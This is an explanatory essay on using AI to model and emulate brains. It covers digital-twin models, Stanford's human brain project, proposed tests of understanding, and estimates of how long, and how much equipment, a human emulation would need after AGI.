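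The model has four parts. The first uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out what it is seeing, and the second accounts for its running and the width of its pupils, which change how its neurons respond. A large core, shared by all the mice, turns the video into a set of visual features. The fourth part combines those features into a prediction for each neuron. In simplified form:

r_i = w_i · F(video, eye position, behavior)

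Here r_i is the predicted response of neuron i, F is the list of features from the core, and w_i lists how much that neuron responds to each feature.

Most of the learning goes into the core, F. To model a new mouse, researchers can keep F and fit mainly the w_i for that mouse's neurons, which takes much less recording than training a new model from scratch. This partly answers the worry that every brain will need its own years of analysis. The model can also predict a neuron's type and location, according to Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function*.

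No neuron's response appears in the formula for any other neuron, so setting r_1 to zero, the nearest equivalent to silencing neuron 1, changes nothing else. In a living mouse, silencing a neuron could affect thousands of others. So although the model can replace a mouse in experiments that vary the picture, it can't predict the effects of changing the brain.

Accurate predictions can also hide differences between models. In October 2026, the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* described leading AI models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers used each model to create images meant to precisely control how strongly neurons fire, then showed the images to monkeys while recording their brain activity. The models performed differently on this harder test.

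### Filling in a wiring diagram

An emulation needs AI to find the values that a wiring diagram leaves out. Jain and Lichtman propose training models on pieces of tissue for which researchers have the full wiring and some recordings of its activity. Given the wiring, the models would search for the synaptic strengths and neuron properties that best reproduce the recordings.

AI systems can also choose the equations, which used to be the modeler's job. They have chosen equations for the simulated zebrafish circuit, and Aster has chosen them for forecasting a real fish's brain activity.

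If this continues, a shortage of skilled labor may soon stop limiting model fitting. But AI can't recover information that the data don't contain. If two neurons always fire together in a recording, the recording leaves their weights ambiguous. A superintelligence might notice this sooner than a student would and recommend silencing one neuron, but someone or something would still have to do the experiment. As analysis gets faster, missing measurements will account for more of the remaining delay.

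### Stanford's plan for a human brain

On 2 November 2026, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected over five years from roughly 100 people (about 140 hours each). Private donors, including the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

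Other organizations have similar plans. In March 2026, Meta released a model that predicts human brain responses (Meta AI, *Introducing TRIBE v2*). According to The Transmitter, several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models have.

The Stanford team will use two kinds of scanner. One is a powerful MRI machine that measures blood flow and oxygenation to about the nearest millimeter but responds too slowly to follow fast activity. The other is a wearable helmet that detects the magnetic fields of active neurons. It is precise to the millisecond but poor at locating their source (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

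The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) reports plans for ten sets of experiments. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The team will test the model on conditions left out of training and on other groups' data, and will compare it with simpler models. The team also wants to predict the effects of perturbations. Daniel Yamins, a project member, told Chan that the aim is to find where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy.

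The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science. Resolution is one obvious concern. A human brain has 86 billion neurons in about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, so a cube one millimeter on a side contains on average

86,000,000,000 ÷ 1,200,000 ≈ 70,000 neurons.

The project's team calls its answer the super-resolution hypothesis. The team expects a model that has to match MRI scans, magnetic recordings and people's behavior all at once to give a sharper picture of brain activity than any of those sources, one that rivals recordings made inside the skull.

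This could be partly true, because two imprecise measurements of the same thing can together rule out possibilities that either would allow alone. But very many patterns of activity among 70,000 neurons produce the same average, and a model can't identify the right one unless something else distinguishes them. For the same reason, the LessWrong memo on emulation is "very skeptical" of a related idea, inferring the rules of synaptic change from coarse measurements.

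The project will probably not have results soon, since as of 11 November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants. A model that predicted brain activity to the nearest millimeter could be valuable in medicine, but it would not be an emulation, because it would not represent neurons or their wiring.

The name "digital twin" also covers much simpler models. In November 2026 Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper, reported that an international team had built twins of 6,986 people from 16 countries. Each twin divides the brain into 90 regions, and the team adjusted the twin's biological equations until its simulated MRI signal resembled the person's own. The twins of healthy people differed from those of people with dementia. The team has yet to test whether the twins predict how someone will change with time or treatment.

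### Three tests of understanding

Of the three jobs of interpretation, explanation seems the hardest to hand over to AI, because by definition people have to be able to follow the result. Jain and Lichtman respond by changing the definition. They argue that evolution built brains by accumulating accidents, some of which became ingenious improvements and others clumsy workarounds, so a simple account that a person could work out by hand may not exist. They would instead judge whether someone understands a circuit by three abilities:

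1. **Simulating its activity.** Given the wiring and the relevant physiological values, some of which AI might infer, can we reproduce how the circuit behaves under many different inputs?
2. **Predicting the effect of perturbations.** Can we say what will happen if someone silences certain neurons, cuts connections or changes the strength of synapses?
3. **Generating realistic wiring.** Can a model learn the rules of neural wiring well enough to produce new connectomes that are statistically, and perhaps functionally, indistinguishable from real ones?

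An advantage of this proposal is that researchers can score the answers. On a small version of the second test, for example, Shiu's fly model does fairly well and the wiring-based worm model does badly.

Jain's team at Google builds AI tools for this work, so the definition favors what the team is good at. It also makes the problem of interpretation smaller simply by defining it narrowly. A program that passes all three tests will not satisfy a neuroscientist who wants to know why the fly's feeding circuit is designed the way it is.

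### The planets without the law of gravity

An essay in The Transmitter argues that prediction and understanding are different, and that the difference has practical consequences. Its main evidence is an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They used Newton's laws to simulate tens of millions of planetary orbits, then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were very accurate.

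They then gave the network further training to output the force acting on each planet. The correct answer is Newton's law of gravity:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant, so halving the distance makes the force four times as strong. The network's forces made no sense and implied a different law of gravity depending on which part of the data the researchers examined. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for solar systems like those in its training data. According to the essay, such a model could never send a rocket to the moon.

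The essay compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well for a thousand years by adding circles to circles. Newton's theory barely improved the predictions at first, but it also explained tides and falling apples. The essay's author worries that neuroscience will end up with models as hard to understand as the brains they imitate. Some researchers have already trained a second network to look for understandable features inside a network trained on brain recordings.

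Vafa's result is a good reason to distrust a model that has passed only the first of Jain and Lichtman's tests. The simulated-zebrafish model that had no wiring information failed on a new pattern for the same reason.

But the result applies to a network trained only to predict. An AI system that writes down explicit equations and tests them on new cases is closer to what Newton did, and the zebrafish search succeeded this way once it had the wiring. The essay's claim that AI models "have not yet learned to explain" seems too broad given the zebrafish result, although that circuit had only 36 units.

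### What an emulation needs beyond prediction

An emulation needs accurate rules for its neurons and synapses more than it needs a theory of the whole circuit. Similarly, a programmer calculating a rocket's path needs to know the force between any two bodies, but not that orbits are ellipses. Vafa's network lacked that force law.

This suggests that an emulation has to pass the first two tests, and that the second is harder. Nobody can check every perturbation, since a mouse has more than two thousand trillion pairs of neurons. Researchers would have to test a sample and trust the model on the rest, which is reasonable only if the model's parts work for the same reasons as the brain's.

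The third test is less important, because someone copying a real brain doesn't need to invent another. But a model that had learned the rules of neural wiring could still help with repairs. It might suggest where a broken fragment of axon belongs, much as knowledge of circuit design helped people fill in the MOS 6502's missing transistors. The model would tend to suggest typical connections, which would be fine for a generic emulation but could erase what was distinctive about a particular person.

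None of the three tests requires a model to learn. The second includes predicting what happens when synapses change strength, but not predicting which synapses an experience will change. A model of a mouse could pass all three and still be unable to remember where it found food. For machine intelligence, this omission matters more than the lack of an explanation that people can follow.

People may still need some explanation, as Lappalainen and colleagues did when they chose a task for training their fly model. Someone also has to work out whether the wiring, the equations or the data are wrong when a model fails. An AI system might do both jobs without producing an account that any person could follow, in which case the project could succeed with little human understanding.

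### What AI cannot hurry

Schons doubts that AI will greatly speed up the whole project. Besides chemistry and physics, he cites the laboratory skills that people acquire only through years of practice, the cost of specialized equipment and the ethics of working with human brain tissue. He adds that a new discovery could make the task larger, for example if modelers turned out to need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

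A simple formula shows why faster analysis has a limited effect:

total time = laboratory time + (analysis time ÷ speed-up)

Wellcome estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take up to 17 years, about five of them for imaging. If everything else were analysis and AI did it instantly, the project would still take about five years, which is only about 3.4 times as fast.

Schons's point about practical skill is harder to assess. The zebrafish dataset took hundreds of attempts, which suggests that experience matters a great deal. AI could help by recording exactly how the successful attempts differed, and robots could then repeat the procedure that worked. That would make later brains quicker to process but might not help much with the first.

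### From AGI to a human emulation

The LessWrong memo estimates how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. Its very optimistic estimate is six months, and its more realistic one is over a year. It assumes that superintelligent AI would make tracing and proofreading essentially free, and would design the experiments and simulations. The remaining work is mostly physical and has to be done in a fixed order.

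| Step | Shortest time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules by which neurons and synapses work and change | Several months, if done by experiment | Neurons grown in dishes take one to three months to mature |
| Build and test mouse emulations | At least several months | Each round of building, testing and correcting takes about two months |
| Scan a human brain | Several weeks for the chemistry, plus imaging | The number of microscopes |

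The second step has to wait for early results from the first, since researchers can't test a mouse scan as an emulation until they know how to make it run. The human scan has to wait for the second step because scanning destroys the brain. If the team later found that it had failed to label an important protein, it would have to scan another brain.

Even the shortest times in the table add up to six months or more. To finish in six months, nearly everything has to work the first time, and simulations of molecules have to replace most of the experiments on growing neurons. These simulations are currently far too slow, and nobody knows how much speed better algorithms could add.

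Getting enough microscopes is another problem. According to the memo, imaging a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 of them, and imaging it in three months would take 64,000. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, and at a rate of 300 the larger order would take more than 200 years. The memo describes the microscopes as simple instruments that factories could mass-produce while other work was going on. But at current prices of $175,000 to $250,000 each, 64,000 would cost $11 billion to $16 billion, and the memo's six-month estimate assumes a total equipment budget of around $10 billion, so mass production would also have to lower the price.

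The figure of 16,000 also depends on engineers being able to combine LICONN's sharpness with the speed of a microscope that is 56 times faster but not yet sharp enough. At LICONN's demonstrated speed, the job would take 900,000 microscopes one year.

It also assumes that one round of imaging is enough. Each round can detect four to six kinds of molecule, and existing methods reach about 20 by staining the same tissue repeatedly. If Schons's worry came true and an emulation required 200 labels, at five per round the team would need 40 rounds:

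16,000 × 40 = 640,000 microscopes for a one-year scan

Checking whether an emulation learns properly would take time too. According to the memo, emulations would probably run at most about five times as fast as a brain, so observing a year of an emulation's life would take at least ten weeks. Errors in the rules for learning might show up only after months, and a careful team might want to start with monkeys before emulating a person.

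The memo could also be too pessimistic. It expresses doubt that a superintelligence could find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, because any method would have to extract petabytes of detail from the tissue, but its author admits to not having looked hard for alternatives. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) compares forecasts about neuroscience from 2014 with what happened and concludes that "We are very bad at predicting exponential technology". The memo is also about copying a particular person. A generic emulation could combine imperfect scans of several brains, so a team that missed something in one scan might not have to start again.

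Six months therefore looks too short unless several uncertain things all go well, while a few years seems plausible if someone is willing to pay. According to the memo, emulation research done before AGI would make little difference, shortening the wait by an estimated half a month if AGI is three years away and three months if it is 20 years away. This may understate the value of early experiments. Superintelligent AI could redo years of analysis quickly, but it would have to wait for mouse brains with the right recordings and labels unless researchers already had them.
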